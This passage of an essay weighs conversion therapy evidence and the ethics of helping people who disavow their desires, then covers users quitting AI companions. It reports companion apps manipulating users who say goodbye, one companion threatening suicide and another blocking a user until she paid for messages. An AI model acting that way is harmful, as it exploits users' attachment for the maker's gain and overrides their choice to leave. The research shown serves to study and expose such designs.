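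In 1980 the DSM-III, the manual's third edition, replaced this with ego-dystonic homosexuality. A desire is ego-dystonic if it conflicts with how a person sees himself or wants to be. To qualify for the diagnosis, a person had to complain that weak or absent heterosexual arousal interfered with heterosexual relationships he wanted, and state that his homosexual arousal was unwanted and persistently distressed him. Rejecting the desire was therefore part of the disorder, so if two men had the same attractions and only one rejected his, only he could be diagnosed.

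The manual attributed ego-dystonic homosexuality to negative social attitudes that the person had absorbed, yet it named the disorder after the attraction rather than the attitudes. Critics pointed out that the manual had no matching diagnosis of ego-dystonic heterosexuality.

The association dropped the category in 1987. It explained that almost all gay people in the United States first went through a phase of finding their homosexuality ego-dystonic, and that clinicians rarely used the diagnosis. Distress about one's sexual orientation remained listed as an example under a catch-all heading until 2013. The World Health Organization kept a similar diagnosis in the ICD-10 and removed it from the ICD-11.

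The association's first reason for dropping the diagnosis matters to anyone advising the young man. If most gay people reject their attraction for a time and later stop, his rejection of it at 20 is weak evidence of what he will think at 30. By contrast, people who want to give up gambling do not usually come to see that wish as a phase.

### Spitzer's 200 interviews

Conversion therapy is an attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Practitioners once gave patients electric shocks or made them vomit, but most now only talk, according to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). The dissent also describes Mathew Shurka, whose therapists told him that being gay was a mental illness. They later blamed his mother and told him to avoid speaking to her, and he barely had contact with her for three years. He became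 more depressed and had suicidal thoughts. The Center for Public Health Law Research cites an estimate that about 698,000 LGBT adults in the United States have received conversion therapy, 350,000 of them as minors.

Spitzer, who had helped to remove homosexuality from the manual, later gave the therapy its best-known scientific support. For a study he published in 2003, he telephoned 143 men and 57 women who said they had become more heterosexual and had stayed so for at least five years. Most reported that their attraction had changed from mainly or only homosexual to mainly or only heterosexual. Spitzer concluded that some highly motivated people could change.

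He had looked only for people who reported success, many of them through ex-gay ministries, so the study could not show how often the therapy worked. It also relied on their memories and honesty. Someone who badly wants to lose a desire, and has told his church that it is gone, has strong reasons to believe it is. Autostraddle's *Philosopher Unsure If The True Self Is Gay* describes Mark Pierpont, a prominent figure in the movement to "cure" homosexuality, who knew throughout that his desire for men had never really left him.

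In 2012 Spitzer repudiated his conclusion. He wrote that he had no way to tell whether the accounts of change were valid, and he apologised to gay people who had wasted time and energy on the therapy because they believed he had proved it worked.

By then, a task force of the American Psychological Association had reviewed 83 studies. It reported in 2009 that few were rigorous and that attempts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to succeed. Some people had learned to ignore their attractions or not to act on them, which is different from losing them. Jackson quotes the report's finding that there is no empirical evidence that any therapy in childhood can alter adult same-sex orientation. She also lists the harms that participants reported, including depression, loss of faith and suicidal thoughts. Many who at first reported benefits later described harm.

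In 2020 John Blosnich and colleagues published an analysis of a survey of about 1,500 American adults from sexual minorities. Those who had undergone attempts to change their orientation had nearly twice the odds of having thought about suicide, even after the researchers adjusted for adverse childhood experiences. The sociologist Paul Sullins reanalyzed the data and objected that some had been suicidal before the therapy, but Blosnich and colleagues rejected his reanalysis. Families who send a child to such a therapist may also be hostile in ways that no survey measures. The harm is therefore less certain than the lack of evidence that the therapy works.

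An assistant can decline to supply conversion exercises without judging the young man's values, because the evidence indicates that such exercises don't work. It would decline to recommend a useless cancer remedy for the same reason. But this argument would fail if someone invented a safe drug that did change orientation, a possibility that the ethicists Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu discussed in 2014. The assistant would then have to decide how much weight to give a wish that shame had produced.

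### Shame that never ends

In *The politics of shame in the motivation to virtue*, Tobin and Moon (2018) draw on interviews with 102 people in a movement to open conservative American churches to LGBT Christians. They distinguish episodic shame, which comes on suddenly, from chronic shame, in which a person feels defective all the time.

Tobin and Moon argue that shame about same-sex attraction does not work like shame about alcoholism, which can lead a drinker to behave better. Trying harder didn't remove their participants' attractions, so the shame had no end. Because sexual orientation is part of how people relate to others, the shame also damaged participants' ability to have relationships at all. A 25-year-old they call Emily had spent 80% of her energy every day trying to eradicate that part of herself, and this had "felt holy". She also kept her friends at a distance in case she came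 to want a life with one of them.

A gay man referred to as Greg later accepted his sexuality and stopped feeling ashamed of his attraction to men. He could still feel ashamed of things he had done wrong, but only things that any straight person might be ashamed of too.

Tobin and Moon found most of their participants through organisations that support LGBT Christians, and do not claim their results apply to everyone. The contrast with alcoholism is also less sharp than it sounds, because addicted people can feel chronically defective too, and some drink because of it. So a helper can't tell from the depth of someone's shame whether that person would be better off without the desire.

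### Chiles v. Salazar

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy. Some of her clients, including minors, hope to "reduce or eliminate unwanted sexual attractions". A 2019 Colorado law banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and support.

On 31 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the law, as applied to Chiles's conversations, restricted speech based on viewpoint. It sent the case back to the lower courts for much stricter review. She had not challenged the ban on physical treatments.

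Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, recalled that psychiatrists had once classed homosexuality as a disorder. If states could ban speech that the profession considered substandard care, he argued, a law of that period could have stopped counsellors from affirming their gay clients. Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the decision, imagined a modern law that banned only affirming therapy and thought it would fail for the same reason. Jackson replied that conversion therapy was a medical treatment that consisted of speech, and that states had always regulated treatments. She thought therapists who practise it harm patients by telling them they need fixing and then setting them a goal they cannot reach.

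The majority did not have to consider why the clients' attractions were unwanted, because the case concerned the counsellor's right to speak. The ruling also does not oblige a counsellor or an AI company to help anyone suppress an attraction, since it limits only what governments may forbid.

Before the Supreme Court ruled in *Chiles v. Salazar*, 30 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) had a law on conversion therapy, and 26 of these banned healthcare providers from practising it. Most of the 30 laws covered only minors. These findings come from research by Monideepa Becerra and Glenn Turner, summarised in Ex-Gay Watch's *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Such laws do not restrict religious providers, according to the Movement Advancement Project's *State Conversion Therapy Laws*. Pluta's *MI agrees not to enforce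 conversion therapy ban to comply with Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reports that Michigan agreed in July 2026 to stop enforcing its ban.

A Colorado act rewrote the state's definition of conversion therapy to cover practices that steer a minor towards any predetermined orientation or identity. The act also lets injured people sue licensed mental health professionals with no time limit, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Civil Actions for Conversion Therapy Survivors* (2026).

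Canada and Germany treat adults who agree to the therapy differently. Since January 2022 it has been a crime in Canada to cause anyone to undergo it, including an adult who consents. Germany's 2020 law bans it for minors, but for adults only if their consent was defective, for example because someone threatened or deceived them. Nobody has threatened the young man, so he could presumably give valid consent in Germany, even if a lifetime of contempt explains why he wants the therapy.

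### Feeling addicted to what one disapproves of

Shame can also make a person think he has a compulsion. The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and colleagues use the term moral incongruence for doing something that one believes is wrong. In *Transgression as Addiction* (2015), they studied two groups of students. Among those who watched pornography, the more religious students watched no more of it than the others, but they were more likely to feel addicted. Their moral disapproval accounted for this link, even after the researchers allowed for how much people watched.

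In a later national survey by Grubbs and colleagues, Americans were more likely to call themselves addicted to pornography if they used it more or disapproved of it more. Someone who says he is addicted may therefore be describing a loss of control, guilt or both.

The ICD-11 includes a diagnosis of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, but distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval is not enough to qualify a person for it. Under the 1980 criteria for ego-dystonic homosexuality, by contrast, a person's distress about his desire helped qualify him for the diagnosis.

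None of this shows that the disapproval is mistaken. A vegetarian who secretly eats bacon has the same incongruence, and she may have good reasons for her principles. If a man tells an assistant that he is addicted to pornography, the assistant can help him watch less, since he thinks he should, without agreeing that he has a disorder. It could also tell him that people who disapprove of pornography often feel addicted to it whether or not they have lost control.

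### Whose true self?

Pierpont eventually left the ex-gay movement. Autostraddle recounts how the philosopher Joshua Knobe used Pierpont's story to compare two views of a man in his position. One observer may think that deep down he always wanted to be with another man and that society taught him this was wrong. Another may think that he is fundamentally a Christian whose desires make it hard to live by his own values.

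Knobe suspected that observers use their own morals to decide what counts as someone's true self. He described a survey in which 200 people read about someone who had changed and said whether the person's true self had emerged. Both liberals and conservatives tended to see the true self in changes they approved of, such as giving up a lucrative job for one that helped others (liberals) or renouncing homosexuality (conservatives).

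George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe reported three experiments in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). Participants were more likely to see behaviour as coming from a person's true self if they considered it good than if they considered it bad, and what they considered good depended on their own values. In the third experiment, this preference held whether the person was acting on a belief or a feeling, so participants were not simply treating one as more authentic than the other.

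Knobe applies this to Frankfurt's example by reversing it. Sandra now has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she did not, because many of her friends use it and she wants to fit in. She rejects her aversion just as the unwilling addict rejects his craving, yet people tend to regard the aversion as part of her true self. Like the young man, she wants to lose a feeling because of the people around her.

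In Knobe's third example, most readers will have no moral opinion about either desire. Sandra is a student who feels drawn to one subject and stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she reflects, she concludes she should study another. Most people say her true self is in the urge she rejects. Knobe suggests that philosophers may have connected reflection with the true self only because the urges people reject are usually to do something bad.

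These experiments are about how people judge others, and Frankfurt could reply that the judgements are mistaken. But they make it hard to defend deferring to second-order desires on the grounds that it seems natural in the addict's case. They also suggest that an assistant shouldn't appeal to the young man's true self to support or oppose his disavowal. A conservative and a liberal would each see their own beliefs in that self, and an assistant trained on people's ratings would probably pick up the raters' opinions.

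### Testing a disavowal

A helper could try to distinguish the young man from the gambler by asking where each disavowal came from. People around the young man despised his attraction, while the gambler wants to stop because he can't pay the rent. But other people's disapproval has also helped many smokers quit, and most of them are glad of it. Believers and those who reject their beliefs usually learn their values from other people. Christman asks whether a person would have resisted the way his desire developed, and that question applies equally well to a disavowal. When he thinks about the sermons of his childhood, the young man might be angry or grateful.

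It may be more useful to ask whether he would still reject the desire if the stigma disappeared. The gambler would still owe the rent even if everyone he knew accepted his betting. If the young man moved to a city where his friends and his church welcomed gay couples, he might stop minding his attraction within a few years. The assistant can only ask him to imagine this, and his answer may be unreliable, since people who have absorbed contempt still feel it after they move. Some users who want to quit something would also lose that wish if the stigma disappeared, such as a man who smokes a little cannabis and worries only about what his mother would think.

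Harm is the clearest difference between the two men. Gambling costs the gambler money he needs, whatever anybody thinks of it, whereas most of the harm the young man faces comes from how others treat him or how he treats himself. But psychiatrists once thought homosexuality was harmful in itself, so an assistant should look for evidence of harm and not settle for an expert consensus. A believer may also think that acting on his attraction would separate him from God, whether or not other people disapprove. And people are entitled to give up harmless things, so an assistant could recommend Bach to the snob who wants to stop loving dance music.

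The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid reflection on the relevant facts. For the young man, these include the therapy's poor record, the many gay people in lasting relationships, and the fact that some churches would accept him and others would not. This seems the fairest test because he does the judging, but its weakness is that someone has to choose the facts. An assistant that kept supplying facts until he agreed with it would be treating him much as a conversion therapist does, though with a different aim.

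The gambler's wish to stop would probably survive all these questions. The young man's might not, but an assistant can't tell in a ten-minute conversation.

### Choosing celibacy

Some gay Christians have considered these facts and still choose not to have sex. Wesley Hill, a New Testament scholar, believes Scripture and Christian tradition reserve sex for marriage between a man and a woman. In *Washed and Waiting* (2010), he writes openly about his loneliness, and thinks a life of obedience can be worth it. Eve Tushnet, a lesbian who converted to Catholicism, argues in *Gay and Catholic* (2014) that celibacy has to be more than a refusal, and describes ways to give and receive love through friendship, service and community life.

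Hill and Tushnet resemble Watson's celibate, who knows what he is giving up. Neither aims to become heterosexual. Like Greenspan's smoker, who still longs for a cigarette but does not light one, they can have the will they want while the attraction remains. Conversion therapists try to remove the attraction, which nobody knows how to do, but a celibate only needs to refrain from acting on it.

The psychological association's task force recognised that some people may reasonably give priority to feeling whole in their experience of themselves, and others to living by their values. It recommended that therapists help clients explore both without imposing an outcome.

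A person can also accept celibacy because the alternatives are frightening. Tobin and Moon interviewed a gay man they call Jamal, whose church let him lead a ministry as long as he stayed celibate. When another member claimed to have seen him on a date, his pastor summoned him to explain. The church expected unmarried heterosexuals to abstain too, but never questioned them like this. Another participant lost about 80% of their friends after they stopped being celibate. A man under such pressure may sincerely believe in celibacy, but he has had little chance to find out whether he would choose it freely.

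### What an assistant could offer the young man

Suppose he writes, "I'm attracted to men and I hate it. How do I make it stop?" The assistant should tell him that no therapy has reliably changed anyone's sexual orientation, that trying to change it may do harm, and that his attraction is not an illness. Some of this contradicts what he has learned, but omitting it would mislead him about what he can achieve. The assistant should not give him exercises for suppressing the attraction, such as snapping an elastic band on his wrist, which some conversion therapists once recommended.

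The assistant could then ask what he is most afraid of. He may fear losing his family, going to hell or never having children, and each fear calls for a different conversation. If he fears for his faith, the assistant could tell him about Christians who have married someone of the same sex and others who are celibate, and point him to what each group has written. If he mentions suicide, his safety comes before any question about which desire to serve. One of the writers Tobin and Moon quote tried to kill himself after ten years of failing to change.

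The assistant should not tell him that he is really gay and that his religion is not part of who he is. It also should not urge him to come out, particularly if he is a teenager who depends on his parents, since some of Tobin and Moon's participants lost their homes when they came out.

If he decides on celibacy, the assistant can help him plan his evenings, find friends who share his beliefs or work out what to say when relatives ask about girlfriends. Colorado's rewritten law leaves room for similar help from a counsellor. It exempts counselling about a patient's sexual behaviour or relationships, as long as the counselling does not steer the patient towards a predetermined orientation.

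The assistant can do all this without calling his attraction shameful or reopening the question every time he asks for help. If he writes a year later that he has met someone, the assistant should be just as willing to help him plan a first date.

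## People who want to stop using AI companions

The gambler and the young man each ask an assistant about a desire for something other than the assistant. AI companions are chatbots that people use mainly as friends, partners or confidants. Some users want to stop talking to the companion itself, and its maker may lose a customer if it helps them leave.

### Trying to leave

Much of the evidence about these users comes from Reddit, where people compare ways of quitting. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examined 79 entries in which people rated a method they had tried. In 28, people had tried using the chatbot less or not at all. Another 12 described replacing it with something similarly appealing, 8 described hobbies, and 7 described connecting with real people. Deleting the app worked for some, but one person had repeatedly deleted a ChatGPT account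 and its chats without quitting. The best method may depend on what someone used the chatbot for. For example, people addicted to roleplay may do better with a substitute that has a plot.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found 36 entries (11%) in which users asked how to quit. Some teenagers deleted Character.AI in moments of clarity and reinstalled it when they felt low. This resembles Schelling's description of people whose two selves take turns in command. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that some users could not stop thinking about a chatbot and became anxious or upset when they tried to give it up. It also says that AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis.

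Some of these people have joined support groups such as Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous (ITAA), which follows the 12-step programme of Alcoholics Anonymous. Coleman's *Rise of the 12-step program for AI addiction* (2026) reports that ITAA began nine years ago with people hooked on games, streaming or social media, and quotes a member who now speaks of a "new AI wave". The news reports cited here follow a November 2026 article in Wired. K-News' *Некоторые пользователи чат-ботов начали обращаться к программе «12 шагов»* (2026), citing that article, reports that ITAA holds about 100 online and 30 in-person meetings a week, with members from more than 80 countries. More than 40 people joined the meeting that Wired's reporter attended, according to Lenta.ru's *Зависимые от ИИ начали собираться на встречи анонимных нейроголиков* (2026). But the meetings are for every kind of technology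 addiction, and K-News notes that Wired gave no figure for chatbot users.

The 12 steps begin with an admission of powerlessness. Anderson and Wood's Instagram experiment suggests this could be risky, because people who had been thinking about addiction felt less in control of their use. But the meetings also offer company, which some members may have wanted from a chatbot.

Forums and support groups can't show how common the problem is, because people go there after deciding that they have it. Other people stop using their companions without a struggle. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes a young man who lost interest in his companion once his exams were over, and a woman who turned to hers after a breakup and needed it less as she recovered.

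### How companions respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in over half of some of the longest ones. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still reply.

To see how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular ones. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and two people judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. The researchers ran this test 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the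 user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt and hinting at something the user would miss.

The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and at the time it sold no premium extras. It may differ from the others in many ways, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie's reply depended on each person's randomly assigned group. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

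| Jessie's reply | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A calm goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| She exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 |
| The user is leaving already? | 43 | 1.0 |
| The user hasn't answered her | 55 | 1.5 |
| She grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| She has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained why people stayed when Jessie had one more thing to say, and anger led people to send more messages in all the manipulative conditions. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. If an app treated these extra messages as signs of engagement, it would be miscounting many attempts to leave.

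These participants had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The experiment shows that a reply can delay someone's departure by a minute or so, but not that such replies make anyone dependent. The replies may also be bad for business, since in a later experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others.

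Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Six of the relationships had ended. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". A man who wanted to leave another app, Kindroid, went back because its characters' moving faces seemed lifelike. When a third user tried to break up with her companion on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself.

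Another woman's companion would block her when they argued. She used up her free messages trying to win him back, and then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships in ways that benefit the product and harm the user.

The interview sample is small, and some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships. Interviews with users also cannot establish what the companies intended. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character based on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have been part of the role. Intent is easier to infer from a fixed message. UBC reports that Character.ai shows a pop-up to people deleting their accounts, warning that they will lose "the love we shared".

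### Cause and correlation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

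People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels on these measures. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Long conversations may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have wanted longer conversations, or a bad month may have caused both.

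The random assignment supports firmer conclusions about voice and topic. At the same level of daily use, people in the voice groups were slightly less dependent than people who typed. But voice users also talked for longer, apparently because they were assigned to voice, so comparing people with equal use leaves out part of voice's effect. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how they would have fared without one.

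Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested chatbots closer to what companion apps sell. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and talked as if it wanted a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

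At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with warm versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. Moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment, and by the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

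Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking". They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because these people came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure includes people who talked to the cold versions, and some people will fit the pattern by chance when their ratings drift up and down. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Among those who also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

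The measure of "wanting" was sadness at the end of conversations, which is quite different from the pull that a cue exerts on Wyvell's rats. The sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so they may just have been sorry that it was ending. The trial gives good evidence that warmth causes attachment, but weaker evidence that it causes anything like a craving. It did not test whether anyone tried to stop and failed.

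### People who want to keep their companions

A 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that the 12 studies it covered had established neither attachment nor behavioural addiction. Better studies might establish either, but for now a developer has little basis for treating heavy users of companions as addicts. Doing so would also risk treating people who are content as if they were ill.

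Many people who use AI companions seem happy with them. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, counts 200 items under positive intimate relationships and 85 under addiction, overreliance and harm to mental health. Several of the forums are for fans of a particular app, so the ratio is weak evidence about users in general. One user was delighted that she and her Replika husband were dressed in red. Users like her have not asked for help to stop, and if they are addicted at all, they resemble Frankfurt's willing addict.

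Some people who want to stop using a companion suffer when a company takes it away. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, but so many people objected that it restored the old model for paying subscribers. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes earlier research in which most participants compared losing a companion to a death and tried to recreate it on another platform. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the case of an isolated user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion. After an update made it colder, the user felt rejected, grieved, and left for good.

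Distress of this kind is poor evidence of addiction. A man whose closest friend moves abroad will also be miserable, and nobody would say he was in withdrawal. Distress is equally poor evidence that a relationship was good for someone, since people grieve for bad relationships too.

The protests do matter for how a companion should let people go. *Disrupted Companionship* cites a study in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI interaction was about to end, especially if they were strongly attached. A user who wants to quit might therefore prefer to choose a last day and know that the companion will not plead with her to stay.

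### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion for a human, its operator must make clear that it is an AI. Operators must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring at-risk users to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default tell the user at least every three hours to take a break and remind them that they are not talking to a human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

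The protocol on suicide might cover a companion that threatens to kill itself. But the law doesn't give adults the right to be kept out at their own request, and it doesn't ban companions from using guilt or pleading when a user says goodbye. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and encouraging greater use, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

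China adopted rules on human-like AI services in 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way out and barred them from obstructing users who wanted to leave. If a user asked to leave, by pressing a button or typing certain words, the service had to stop promptly. Providers could not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and they had to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. They also had to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in extreme cases.

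The rule on leaving would prohibit most of the farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, and nobody has to diagnose the user to apply it. The duty to assess dependence is more worrying because it requires the company to monitor people's feelings, and a detector of compulsive users will wrongly flag many people who are not compulsive.

### "Don't let me talk to you tonight"

Suppose a woman spends most evenings talking to an AI companion. At nine one night she writes, "Don't let me talk to you tonight." At ten she comes back, wanting to talk about an awful phone call with her sister.

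A companion that served her choice would probably remind her once of what she had said, then talk to her. But her case is harder for this view than the gambler's. He had asked betting operators to turn him away, whereas she asked the companion itself, an hour ago, and that request was also a choice. A defender of this view who thinks people should be free to commit themselves in advance could therefore say that the companion should refuse to talk to her.

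She has made an advance commitment, so a companion that served her endorsed desire would refuse, and would have to do so in very few words. An assistant that refuses to name a betting site can still keep the gambler company, but she asked her companion to withhold company itself. If it explained its refusal at length, sympathised about her sister and asked how she was feeling, it would break its promise. It could say that it was keeping to her request and would be there tomorrow, and then stop replying.

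Her reasons matter on the third view. She may want to spend her evenings with her husband, or need to sleep. Or she may be embarrassed by something she values because a colleague laughed at people who talk to chatbots. Earlier conversations may show the companion which it is. If they don't, it can't find out at ten o'clock without starting the conversation she wanted to avoid, so it should keep her out tonight and ask tomorrow, even though she loses an evening if she was only embarrassed.

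Harm reduction would allow a short conversation. The companion could agree to talk about the phone call for ten minutes, avoid questions meant to keep her talking, suggest a friend she might ring, and end when the time was up. This might suit someone who wants to talk less, but it would suit her badly if, like a drinker who can't stop at one glass, she usually stays up until three after sending one message.

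On any of these views, the companion should answer if she is in danger. If she mentions suicide, it should reply and give her a crisis line, whatever she asked for earlier.

### A judge with something to gain

At ten o'clock the woman might say that she has thought about it and really does want to talk. Somebody has to decide whether she has reconsidered or is giving in. In one respect the companion is well placed to decide, because it may have read more of her thoughts than anyone else has, including several months of her reasons for wanting to stop.

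The companion, or at least its maker, also has a conflict of interest. She misses a conversation if the companion wrongly keeps her out, but if it wrongly lets her in, she loses the evening she was trying to protect and the company gains an hour of use. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and extra purchases, so wrongly letting her in usually earns the company more. The companion may come to favour letting her in even if nobody at the company planned it, because training on user feedback can favour whatever reply she welcomes at ten o'clock.

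A company could also be biased towards cutting users off. If it feared lawsuits, it might lock out anyone who joked about talking to its chatbot too much, which would hurt lonely people. A non-profit that ran a companion might have no commercial stake at all. Even then, the companion would influence the judgement it is supposed to report. The woman who meant to delete Replika began to doubt her decision after reading its farewell. If someone had asked her at that moment which desire she endorsed, Replika would have influenced her answer. For the same reason, most people would not let a friend who begs someone to stay decide whether that person really wants to leave.

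So a companion should not decide the question if it can be settled another way. The woman could choose the hours at a calm moment and set the limit in the app's settings. The app would then close the conversation without consulting the model, and she could not reopen it by arguing with the companion at ten o'clock. As with the phone limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, any change she made would take effect only the next day.

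A complete lock would block too much for many users. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, a third of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. If the woman's companion also helps her with invoices, she may want it to keep doing that but decline to chat. It would then have to decide whether a message about a difficult client was a request for help with work or for companionship. That is a smaller judgement than whether she has changed her mind, but the company that runs the companion would still gain when it chatted with her by mistake.

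Outsiders could check which way a companion errs when a user who asked to be kept out tries to return. De Freitas and colleagues tested each app with 200 scripted goodbyes, and a regulator could do the same with scripted requests to be kept out. It could have test users return after an hour with various excuses, count how often each companion let them in, and publish the results. A company that wanted to be trusted could also stop counting use as a success when it came after a goodbye or during hours when the user had asked to be kept out.
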